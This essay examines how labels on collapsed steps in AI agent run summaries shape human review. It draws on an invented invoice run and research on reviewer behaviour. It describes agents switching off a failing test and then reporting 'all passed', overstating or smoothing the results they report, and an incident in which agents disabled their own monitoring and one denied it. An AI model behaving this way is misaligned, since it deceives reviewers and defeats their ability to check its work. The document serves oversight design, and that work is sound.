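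On phones, the pattern was reversed. In *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search* (2019), 31 people used search pages with snippets of one, three or five lines. Five lines helped people find a particular site but hindered those looking for information. One line gave them too little information, and a one-line label may give even less, because a search result normally has a title as well. *What snippet size is needed in mobile web search?* reports that long snippets on phones made searches slower but no more accurate. These studies don't establish a single best length, and the best length probably depends on the screen and the task.

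Longer text can also attract clicks without helping people choose. In another experiment, 53 people searched news articles, with results that showed the title alone or with one, two or four snippets. People generally preferred the longer versions and thought them more informative, but they identified relevant articles about equally well with all four. With more text, they clicked on more of both the relevant and the irrelevant articles.

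That would do little for the invoice reviewer, who can open only six steps. If longer labels make every step look more interesting, the reviewer will open six just as quickly and choose much the same mix. The added words need to help the reviewer tell the steps apart.

*Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality* reports experiments that changed one attribute of a search summary at a time. Some changes made no difference, but others led people to give higher ratings to qualities that had nothing to do with the change. A well-written label could likewise mislead reviewers by making the work beneath it seem better than it is.

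Extra words burden screen reader users most. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that blind users spend an average of 106 seconds going through search results, compared with about 36 seconds for sighted users. Only 13% of blind users go beyond the first page, compared with 43% of sighted users, and most blind users open only the top two results. A blind reviewer may therefore not reach a defect in step 8.

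Word order therefore matters as well as length. If the departure comes first, a listener can skip to the next label once they have heard it, and a sighted reader will still see it when a narrow window cuts off the end of the line.

### Inviting a click or making it unnecessary

The better a label describes a step, the less reason there is to open it, which can be a problem when the reviewer ought to look inside. Chapekis and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI Overviews, which are associated with fewer clicks and more abandoned sessions. They also cite earlier research in which summaries and snippets on search pages affected how credible people found the results.

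Making labels vague so that reviewers have to open the steps would probably backfire. People rarely open hidden material, which suggests that most reviewers given a vague label would move on, and the reviewer of the invoice run doesn't have time to open steps just to find out what they contain.

Hiding half the information may not help either, even if it is easy to reveal. Trip Database's *snippets in trip 2* (2007), from the blog of a medical search engine, describes a plan to show only titles and reveal each snippet when the user moved the mouse over it. The blogger asked for advice from researchers who had tracked people's eyes as they used Microsoft's search engine. They replied that, in their earlier work, the mental effort of deciding whether to look at the hidden text usually outweighed the benefit of fitting more results on the page, and that people could no longer scan the list quickly.

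The reply is only an email about unpublished details, but its reasoning applies directly to collapsed steps. Reviewers must decide whether to open each step, and a label with too little information makes that decision harder. If four more words would settle it, reading them on every visit takes less effort than wondering each time whether to click.

A good label resolves the dilemma by moving the reviewer's estimate of p, the chance of a problem, well above or below the break-even probability, as the step's contents justify. Suppose 0.2% of steps labelled "Deleted 4 temporary files, all created during this run" contain a problem. Opening one is worth 70 cents and costs $3, so the reviewer should leave it closed. If 60% of steps labelled "Switched off rounding test after it failed" contain a problem, opening one is worth $210, so it should be opened. Had the labels been "Removed temporary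 files" and "Updated tests", the reviewer would have put the chance of a problem at around 2% for both and had no basis for choosing between them.

Sometimes a label contains enough information for the reviewer to act immediately. A reviewer who knows that the rounding test matters could read that the agent had switched it off and send the run back without opening step 8. The opening rate for that step would then fall, even though the review had gone better. This is one reason to test labels by whether reviewers catch the defect as well as whether they click.

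### Four labels from the invoice run

Here are four of the twelve labels, rewritten by the procedure. The additional details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Changed the tax calculation | Tax calculation: new rates from 1 January; rounding code unchanged |
| 8 | Updated tests | Switched off rounding test after it failed; changed amounts in 5 others |
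| 9 | Ran tests: all passed | Tests: 47 passed, 0 failed, 1 switched off (rounding) |
| 11 | Removed temporary files | Deleted 4 temporary files, all created during this run |

The old label for step 6 names an action and an object but gives no result. The new one gives the date the rates take effect, which the reviewer can compare with the instruction they wrote. It also includes "rounding code unchanged", which would be unnecessary on most runs but belongs here because new rates can produce new fractions of a cent, and a reader might assume the agent had dealt with them.

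Step 8's label changes most. It gives the departure first, then the reason for it, and the five routine edits last. The routine edits still need a mention because a reviewer who expected one edit and found six might wonder which of the others to worry about. The label doesn't call the disabled test a mistake, since there can be good reasons to switch off a test and the reviewer can open the step to see whether the agent had one.

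The old label for step 9 was true but covered only the tests that ran. The new label accounts for all 48 tests, so a reader can see that one isn't counted as passing. Someone worried about the tests could still read the wrong label first when choosing between steps 8 and 9, but it would now direct them to the rounding test instead of reassuring them.

The rewrite makes step 11 less interesting. In any deletion, the agent may have removed something it shouldn't have. But if it created all four files during the run, it deleted nothing that existed beforehand. The reviewer can leave the step closed and spend the 90 seconds on the tax calculation.

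The four old labels contain 13 words and the new ones 40. At 240 words a minute, the extra 27 words take about seven seconds to read, or about 23 cents of the reviewer's time. A screen-reader user would need about 20 seconds if the difference between screen-reader and sighted users that Kodandaram and colleagues cite for search results holds here. Both times are far shorter than the 90 seconds it takes to open a single step. If all twelve labels grew by the same amount, a sighted reviewer would need about 20 more seconds, a third of the minute set aside for reading labels and reaching a verdict. That is probably close to the limit for a run of this length, and a run with sixty steps would need shorter labels or fewer of them.

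A reader can work out nearly the whole defect from steps 6, 8 and 9. The rates changed, the rounding code didn't, and the test that checks rounding failed and no longer runs. An agent that had just disabled a failing test might not report this, but a program could supply most of it without relying on the agent. It could take the counts in step 9 from the test log, find the disabled test by comparing the list of tests before and after the run, and check each deleted file against the record of files the agent had created.

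## Labels that mislead the reviewer

A count such as "Read 3 files" comes straight from the log, but a label that describes what a step achieved usually comes from a language model, either the agent itself or a second model that condenses the trace. The label's scent is only as good as that model's account, which is sometimes second-hand. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an admission by Anthropic that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. If a subagent had changed the invoice tests, the label on step 8 could be a summary of the subagent's own summary of that change.

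When a label makes a step look safer than it is, the reviewer may leave it closed even though it is worth opening.

### How often agents misdescribe their work

The closest evidence comes from the reports that agents write when they finish. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of what the agent had done. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. The paper's accuracy figures for an automatic checker imply that about one claim in five had this problem. At that rate, two or three of the twelve invoice labels would be wrong. Labels are probably more reliable, because final reports are full of conclusions, while a label such as "Read the invoice code" is hard to get wrong.

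Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and found that the agent had overstated its success in 69% of them. *AgentSWE* (2026), a smaller study that tested whether coding agents can build other agents, found the same bias. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with it. Reviewers can therefore trust a label that reports unfinished work more than one that reports success.

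Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes with a description for the reviewer) and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them.

The researchers scored each description from 0 to 1. Up to 0.4 depends on whether the kinds of file it mentions were among those changed, up to 0.3 on whether its length suits the amount of code, and up to 0.3 on whether its wording suits the type of task. Anything below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. A description that is completely wrong about the kinds of file can score at most 0.6, so it always falls below that threshold. But "Updated tests" could score well on the invoice run, because the agent did change test files. Two of the researchers checked 600 descriptions by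 hand and found that the score had caught 55% of the misaligned ones.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's descriptions matched theirs, on measures of similarity in meaning. A description can score well on these measures by covering the right subject, even if what it says is false. The 37% is therefore a better guide than the 1.7% to how far reviewers should trust labels.

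Reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged for poor descriptions and 80% of the rest. Much of that gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote more than half of the flagged requests. Reviewers accepted only 3% of those. For the other four agents combined, they accepted about 82% of unflagged requests and 62% of flagged ones, so a poor description didn't stop most of the flagged requests, though some may have contained good code.

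### The label restates the plan

A model that labels a step may have access to the agent's plan, which describes the step more neatly than a long list of tool calls does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports draw on plans in this way. They sorted the actions in each plan, log and report into six types and compared the sequences. When an agent had followed its plan, the report resembled the log. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The measure is coarse because a typical report made only four claims, and the study doesn't establish why reports drift toward the plan.

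On step 8 of the invoice run, a label reading "Updated old tax amounts in tests" would probably repeat the plan almost word for word and leave out the disabled test.

A reviewer can recognise this fault by asking whether the agent could have written the label before starting the step. It could have written "Updated old tax amounts in tests" in advance, but not "Changed amounts in 5 tests", because it learned the number by doing the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface should mark unplanned actions and planned steps with no matching action. On the invoice run, it would mark the disabled test as an unplanned action.

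### The label drops a doubt

One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection was investigating why an app played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one audio stream might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated as fact that the stream "doesn't carry audio data", though none of the later tests isolated it as the cause. The same mistake is easy to make in a one-line label, because "might" and "according to one source" are the easiest words to cut.

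Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They used questions from four existing benchmarks to study seven AI systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one language-model agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A third model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim).

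Every system smoothed at least a fifth of its conclusions enough to score 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. On the benchmark with the most reports, the share ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, with Claude Opus 5.5 at about half. The systems generalized results from one setting to all settings, combined separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Smoothing was stronger when the question asked which of two approaches was better, perhaps because the system then had to choose one.

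These shares may be somewhat too high. Two people also scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the model had scored that high. The two people gave matching scores 58% of the time, so the judgement is partly subjective.

Step 3 of the invoice run, "Looked up the new rates", could easily hide a doubt. The agent might have found the standard rate on the tax authority's website but the rate for books only in an accountant's blog post from the previous year. The label "Confirmed the new rates" would then be true only of the standard rate. A program can flag such steps by searching the detail for hedges such as "assume", "probably" and "couldn't confirm" and checking whether the label contains one too, but it will miss any doubt the agent didn't write down.

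### The label merges a risky action with routine ones

A label for a group of actions tends to describe what most of them have in common, so it leaves out exceptions, and dangerous actions are usually exceptions. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about one action in 310 matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

Agents also seem to be worse at summarising groups of changes than single ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worse at summarising a whole pull request. Writing a step label is closer to summarising a pull request. Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that fully or partly failed to match the code, and found that 22% left out significant changes. For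 refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, the figure was about 41%.

One recommended check is whether a description seems too brief for the amount of code changed. This would catch a forty-file edit labelled "Minor fixes", but "Updated tests" doesn't look too short for six small edits. A better sign in that case is a vague verb such as "Updated", which could mean either changing an expected value or switching off a test. A program that sorts logged actions by type could flag any step that mixes ordinary edits with a deletion or a disabled check.

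### The label reports success after a weakened check

"Ran tests: all passed" is convincing because the log behind it is real. Yang and colleagues describe several cases in which a real check gave a false impression:

- An agent ran a program that looks for code errors but kept only the line stating that it had checked 236 files. The agent reported "All clean", and a later check found a formatting error.
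- A plug-in started properly in a test that used a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that it would start normally, and it hung as soon as the user tried it.
- An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy. The health check was about the previous version, which was still running.

In *AgentSWE*, four of the six unsupported reports about newly built agents stated that code worked or that the agent had verified it, although the code had never run in its final form. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one agent had falsely denied weakening its monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A checklist of requirements can also contain false claims if the agent fills it in itself.

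A reviewer can recognise a weakened check only by comparing it with the check they expected. The warning signs are that the agent edited the tests during the run, fewer tests ran than before, the agent changed the code after the last test, or the result belongs to a different version. A program can look for all four. On the invoice run it would find the first two, because the agent edited the tests and the number that ran fell from 48 to 47.

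Usability consultant Jakob Nielsen described a similar problem on websites in his 2004 column *Deceivingly Strong Information Scent Costs Sales*. According to the summary in HCI Bibliography's *Alertbox*, users often overlook a product's real location if another part of the site seems the perfect place to look. To a reviewer worried about the tests, step 9 of the invoice run seems the perfect place to look. The column's remedies were clear labels and cross-references. On step 9, a cross-reference could read "1 test switched off in step 8".

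### The label sounds alarming when nothing is wrong

Agents often make small mistakes and correct them at once. A program that writes a warning whenever "error" appears in a tool's output will flag every one. Suppose the invoice agent mistypes a file name, gets an error and opens the right file a second later. Labeling the step "Error reading rate table" would mislead the reviewer, because the error did occur but the agent had already recovered from it by the end of the step.

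If five of the twelve labels were like this, opening those steps would take seven and a half of the nine minutes available for reading, leaving time for one other step. After a few such runs, a reviewer would sensibly stop opening steps with alarming labels, and would then miss one that did need checking.

The evidence for this last step comes from websites and is indirect. According to HCI Bibliography's summary of a 2011 column, Nielsen argued that users who have had repeated bad experiences with a design technique avoid it every time, even where it would help them. In *Information Scent*, Nielsen also warns that people who meet misleading links too often stop using the site. Making the warning label more prominent may not bring them back. In the *Banner blindness* experiments, people searching for a particular item often overlooked the distinctive banner meant to draw attention to it.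 Those banners weren't false alarms, so the study shows only that people can miss a conspicuous label.

A warning is a false alarm when the same step contains both the error and its correction. The label can then give the outcome, such as "Loaded rate table", with the error left in the step's details. A team can also count how often each type of warning indicates a real problem, and drop the types that almost never do.

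### Writing labels from the log

The software around the agent, not the agent itself, records each action in the log as it happens, so a label built from the log can't describe an action that never took place. Such a label can also get numbers right. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14, when a program that counted the items would have found ten.

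But a log shows only which commands ran and what they returned. "Checked 236 files" would have been a truthful label for the filtered check, but many readers would still have taken it to mean that the files were clean. A log also doesn't record why a command ran, so labels built only from logs tend to look like "Read 3 files". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", are the ones readers most need to check and logs are least able to confirm. Outcome claims made up about a third of the claims in agents' reports.

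A program can supply a label's counts, names and test results, while a model writes the words around them. The program then rejects any label containing a number or file name that isn't in the log.

The model also needs to see the full detail of the step and be told not to overstate it. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this on two research agents, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more for smoothing.

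| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions not to overstate | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

With both changes, the agents kept much more of the uncertainty in their sources. Their reports also grew by 30% to 40%, and a one-line label has little room for extra text.

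### Checking labels with a second model

A second model can compare each label with the detail of its step and flag any that don't match. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a similar checker for final reports. It splits a report into claims, compares each with the record and looks for the kinds of error they had catalogued. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers excluded claims they couldn't settle from the records, and those claims are probably the hardest for a checker too.

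FaithDetector detected, for example, that a list described as having "infinite scroll" actually had a "Load more" button. It also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't checked afterward that the file existed.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when most labels are accurate. Suppose a team checks 1,200 labels, from 100 runs like the invoice run, and 2% of them are wrong. A checker with FaithDetector's error rates would flag 21 of the 24 wrong labels and about 26 of the 1,176 accurate ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. A reviewer could still open every flagged label, since there would be only about one every two runs, but people would start to ignore a checker with three times as many false alarms.

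A poor checker can also be far too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't settle, then judged 99 of them by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported. It was smaller and older than the one in FaithDetector. It also came from the same family as most of the agents it was checking, and models can favour work like their own. The two results differ so much that a team can't assume its checker works and needs to test it on labels it has already judged by hand, including some it has deliberately made wrong.

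### Linking each claim to its evidence

A link from a label to the exact log entry lets a reviewer check the claim without reading the whole step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend different links for actions and outcomes. "Deleted 4 temporary files" should link to the command that deleted them, while "Rounding still works" should link to whatever the agent did to verify it.

People seldom open links, just as they seldom open collapsed steps. Links can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Even a careful citation may lead only to evidence that supports the claim. In Yang and colleagues' example, the claim that the service was healthy would have come with a working link to a real health check, but of the wrong version.

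Showing that a label has no link to supporting evidence helps even a reviewer who clicks on nothing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any of them. A program could have checked for a test run and shown the label as "All tests pass (no test run found)".

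## Deciding what the top level must show without a click

Since most steps will stay closed, a designer has to decide which facts, besides a missing test run, shouldn't depend on a click.

A fact belongs at the top level if it could change the verdict and the reviewer would otherwise assume the opposite. Anyone who reads "Ran tests: all passed" will assume that all the original tests ran, so the disabled rounding test meets both conditions. The fact that the agent took the tax rate for books from an old blog post also meets both. The fact that it deleted four temporary files it had created meets neither.

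A good label can state some of these facts, but it has only one line and may be wrong. The designer can leave a step closed and rely on its label, show it already open, or block approval until the reviewer opens it. The designer can also show a few randomly chosen steps open, or replace the step labels with a list of what the work had to achieve and what the agent assumed. Most of these choices take more of the reviewer's time, and some can leave people overconfident.

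### A sensible process and a wrong answer

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested several displays for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its standard display resembles a collapsed run summary. It shows the plan, describes each action, keeps screenshots, and lets users collapse the actions under each planned step into a short summary. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with agents.

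In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One task was to work out how much a family with two young children would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, made in six attempts, was to estimate the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got to the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent raised the question and one because they happened to be watching.

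The estimated price and the assumed address belong at the top level. Either could change the answer, and most people would assume the agent had looked up the price and knew where they lived. A line reading "Youth price not found; used an estimate" would have shown the problem to all six participants.

Some participants would still have accepted the answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. In a pizza-ordering task, another participant read the log and believed its record of three items going into the cart, although the cart contained two.

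Participants found the standard display long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter ones, all built by hand by the researchers. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for the answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to judge whether a finished answer was correct, and they could still consult the full trace.

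| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the requirements list may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. Its users also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for citations, and this extra reading could account for some of its advantage. The percentages for wrong answers come from only 23 judgements per display.

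In their explanations, participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, or that they would have done much the same. A flowchart encourages this because it can look identical on a good run and a bad one. For the aquarium task, "Find the youth price, find the pass price, calculate the saving" is the right approach even if the agent makes up the youth price.

The twelve invoice labels have the same weakness. They show that the agent understood the job, but they would be the same with or without a disabled test. A reviewer who checks only whether the steps make sense judges the work by its plan, as many of the interviewed developers did.

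Removing the process entirely also caused problems. Several participants felt lost with the requirements list because they couldn't see how its items fit together, and one said they mostly had to check the whole trace themselves.

### Requirements, assumptions and green ticks

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements list to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the standard display for four and the new one for the other four. They had about five minutes for each answer.

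People judged 73% of answers correctly with the standard display and 77% with the new one, or 35 and 37 out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so in this sample the list did not help people catch more errors. The two additional correct judgments with the new display came from correct answers that people had rejected with the old one.

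When people caught an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. Worryingly, when they missed one, their average confidence in their wrong verdict rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Both results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The range of plausible effects on time includes no effect, and the range for confidence only just excludes it.

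The green ticks are one likely cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. To a reader, a tick suggests that somebody other than the agent has checked the work. One participant complained that the ticks made the system look completely sure of itself. A reviewer whose standard for approval is "it did everything I asked for" can also see at a glance that a column of ticks meets it, and has no obvious reason to keep reading.

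The invoice run could easily have a list like this. "All tests pass" would get a green tick and mislead the reviewer, just as the label on step 9 does. A stricter requirement would expose the defect. The details below are invented.

| Requirement or assumption | What the top level shows | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Every original test still runs and passes | Not met: rounding test switched off | A program, from the test lists |
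| Each rate comes from the tax authority | Standard rate: yes. Books: no official source found | A program, from the list of pages used |
| Invoice totals are correct to the cent | Not checked | Nobody |
| Assumption: December orders invoiced in January use the new rates | Needs a decision | The reviewer |

The "who checked it" column lets a reviewer tell a test result from the agent's opinion. A "not checked" entry is just as important. Participants in the second study wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and one ranked the requirements list first because the other displays couldn't show this.

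The agent had to choose how to handle December orders, and the instruction may not have covered this. Its assumption could affect thousands of invoices, but no test would fail whichever option it chose. A step label would probably read "Changed the tax calculation", while a list of assumptions lets the reviewer confirm or correct the choice in a few seconds.

A requirements list can include only what someone thought of. If nobody had written down that the original tests must still run, every other row could have a green tick and the defect would get through. The people who know the work should therefore write the requirements before the run starts. A short list shouldn't reassure anyone, and two participants in the third study worried that a display with few or no assumptions had probably left some out. The steps should also remain available below the list, since people need the process to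 make sense of the result.

### Options the agent turned down

An agent's choice is easier to judge alongside the alternatives the agent rejected. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that draws a research agent's run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and why.

They compared Atlas with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs, one in each workspace, on questions they had chosen. In a survey beforehand, 13 said they usually skimmed an agent's outputs and concentrated on whatever looked important, and only two said they read them from beginning to end. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and the agent typically put off 22 options and ruled out six.

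The chat log described these options too, but participants often failed to notice them. In Atlas they found them easily, and eight treated them as a list of things to try next. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Both contained the same information, so the difference came from how easy it was to find. Readers may miss a fact in the middle of a long log even when they don't have to click to see it.

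These results are ratings and preferences. Suh and colleagues didn't count the errors people found, and they state that the study doesn't establish whether Atlas makes checking more accurate. The Magentic-UI results are a reason for caution, because a display can make people feel better informed without helping them catch more mistakes.

Six participants went on to use Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is only one case, but the summary should have included that failure. Adding new views also had a weakness in the trial, because most of the six stayed in the chat and didn't discover Atlas's other ways of arranging the results on their own.

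When the rounding test failed in the invoice run, the agent could have corrected the rounding code or asked the reviewer what to do. "Rounding test failed; switched it off instead of changing the rounding code" makes the decision plain in one line. A summary doesn't have room for a line on each of the 28 options from a typical Atlas run, so it should include only those that would have changed the result.

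### Showing steps already open

Showing the detail from the start is the most direct way to remove the click. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested something close to this with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions an agent proposed, six of which broke a rule the user had set. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file it had built from raw invoice rows.

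The volunteers saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| All of that, the user's rule and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

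People who saw the full log without having to click approved far fewer forbidden actions than those who saw only a description, and took about 22 seconds longer over each decision. The screen with the log also reminded them of the rule, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the log. Adding a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When violations depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with or without the sentence.

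The volunteers had good reason to read carefully, since half the actions were forbidden. Their logs covered at most 12 steps of a task, and they read them to decide on a single action. A reviewer who has to read the contents of every step in a run has much more to get through.

Opening all twelve steps of the invoice run by default would give the reviewer 18 minutes of reading. A reviewer who read carefully from the top would finish step 6 as the ten minutes ran out and never reach the disabled test in step 8. They would be about as likely to miss the defect as if every step were closed.

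An open step also attracts attention only if most others are closed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It recommends that tools show important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used. A designer following this advice would open the exceptions and leave routine steps closed.

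### Making reviewers engage

A stricter design blocks approval of the run until the reviewer has opened certain steps. This resembles cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts quick judgements with a checklist, a pause or a question.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They asked 199 people to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in photographs of meals. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing them.

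When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm from bad advice, but it made no difference to performance across all the questions. On questions where the AI was wrong, people did best in the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits of forcing were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

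In that experiment, the AI's advice was hidden until people clicked, so those who didn't click had to think for themselves. A collapsed step instead hides the evidence against the AI, and a reviewer who doesn't click sees only the agent's account. The experiment therefore supports asking reviewers what they expect before they see the labels, but it doesn't show that making them open steps would work.

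Later evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

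The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only from the what-if group, not from the control group, who simply clicked "Proceed". After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft accurately. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend asking about assumptions, but these conflicting results give a designer little reason to make every reviewer answer such questions.

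Requiring reviewers to open steps doesn't ensure that they read them, since they can open twelve steps in twelve seconds. People also switch off checks that interrupt them too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had approved actions automatically. Some had turned on a mode that allowed everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

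Even reviewers who keep checking may do so less thoroughly over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents. They approved 27.9% of the work in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code per review. They didn't become more lenient towards code written by people. Some of the change may have been sensible, because the agents may have improved during the seven months, and the study can't separate that explanation from less careful reviewing. A team should still be wary of judging a compulsory check by how well it works in the first week.

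Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest interventions for the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For agent runs, the best candidates are actions that nobody can undo, such as sending invoices to customers or deleting their records. Requiring reviewers to open such a step takes the same 90 seconds as for any other step, but these steps are rare and the review is the only chance to catch a mistake.

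### Opening a random sample

Unlike rules about which steps to open, a random sample doesn't depend on someone predicting where problems will occur. The software picks a few steps from each run and opens them, regardless of their labels. The reviewer shouldn't pick them, because people will choose steps that look interesting.

Opening a step at random is a poor way to catch one particular defect. If the software opens one of the twelve invoice steps at random, and the reviewer spots a bad step 70% of the time, the chance of finding the disabled test is about 6%. Over many runs, though, random sampling reveals kinds of problems that no rule covers and lets the team estimate how often ordinary steps go wrong.

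Suppose 2% of all steps contain a problem and a reviewer catches 70% of the problems in the steps they read. The reviewer would have to read about 71 random steps to find one problem, which would take an hour and three quarters and cost $214 at $120 an hour. That is still worth the money if each find avoids a $500 loss. It wouldn't feel worthwhile to someone who had just read 70 sound steps, though, and boredom could easily lower the 70% catch rate. Spreading the sample over several people would help.

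Yu and colleagues propose that teams look for long streaks of approvals by a single reviewer and have someone else inspect them. A long streak may just mean that the agent did good work. Taking the random steps from those approvals would test whether it did, without making the second reviewer repeat the whole review.

### A rule for the invoice run

The simplest rule that would expose the invoice defect is to open by default any step that changes a test. This opens step 8 and leaves the other eleven steps closed.

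The rule adds a minute and a half of reading for a reviewer who would have approved the run after one minute, but no time for one who intended to use the full ten minutes, because step 8 takes the place of one of the six steps they would have opened. A reviewer who picked six steps at random had a 35% chance of finding the problem, and with step 8 already open the chance is 70%. The 70% figure assumes that reviewers read the open step. If they scroll past it half the time, the chance falls back to 35%.

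The extra reading time adds up over many runs. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that agents changed test files in 49.6% of the pull requests that changed the code under test. For someone who reviews twenty such runs a day, the rule would open a step in about ten of them and add 15 minutes of reading. The added time may be longer, because Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests with tests tend to be larger and take longer to complete than those without.

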